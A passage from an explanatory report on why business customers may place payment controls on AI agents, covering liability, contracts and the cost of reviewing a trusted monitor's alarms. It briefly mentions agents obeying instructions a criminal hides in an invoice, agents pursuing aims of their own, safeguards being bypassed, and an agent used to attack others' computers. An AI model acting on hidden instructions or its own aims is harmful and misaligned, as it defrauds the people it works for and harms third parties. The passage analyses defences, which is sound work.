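### Why customers may check anyway

Customers can act without waiting for these laws. Companies guarded their payments against dishonest employees and forged invoices long before they used AI. They limit how much one person can spend, require separate approval for new suppliers and compare their accounts with bank statements. The same controls work on an agent, whether it has made a mistake, followed instructions that a criminal hid in an invoice or pursued an aim of its own. The risk of hidden instructions may be reason enough to keep these controls, since the International AI Safety Report found in late 2025 that sophisticated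 attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

A company may also be liable for what its software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. Developers have a commercial reason to help customers check, because worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to wider use of agents, according to Casper and Mindermann. The Illinois law may also help. It places no duties on ordinary business users, but it is likely to change contracts and purchasing, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). For example, a customer could refuse to buy an agent until it had seen a summary of the developer's audit.

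These incentives work best against large losses. At $100 an hour, a five-minute review costs about $8. If only one alarm in 1,100 is genuine, as with the trusted monitor in the earlier example, reviews pay for themselves only if each genuine alarm saves the company more than about $9,000. A company protecting its own money would therefore hold a $50,000 payment to a new account but ignore a $500 discrepancy, and the scattered thefts would continue.

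A customer also has less reason to prevent harm to other people. If the agent used the customer's computers to attack someone else's, the customer might not lose anything or notice the attack. A court could order the customer to pay damages, but only if the victim could trace the attack to them.
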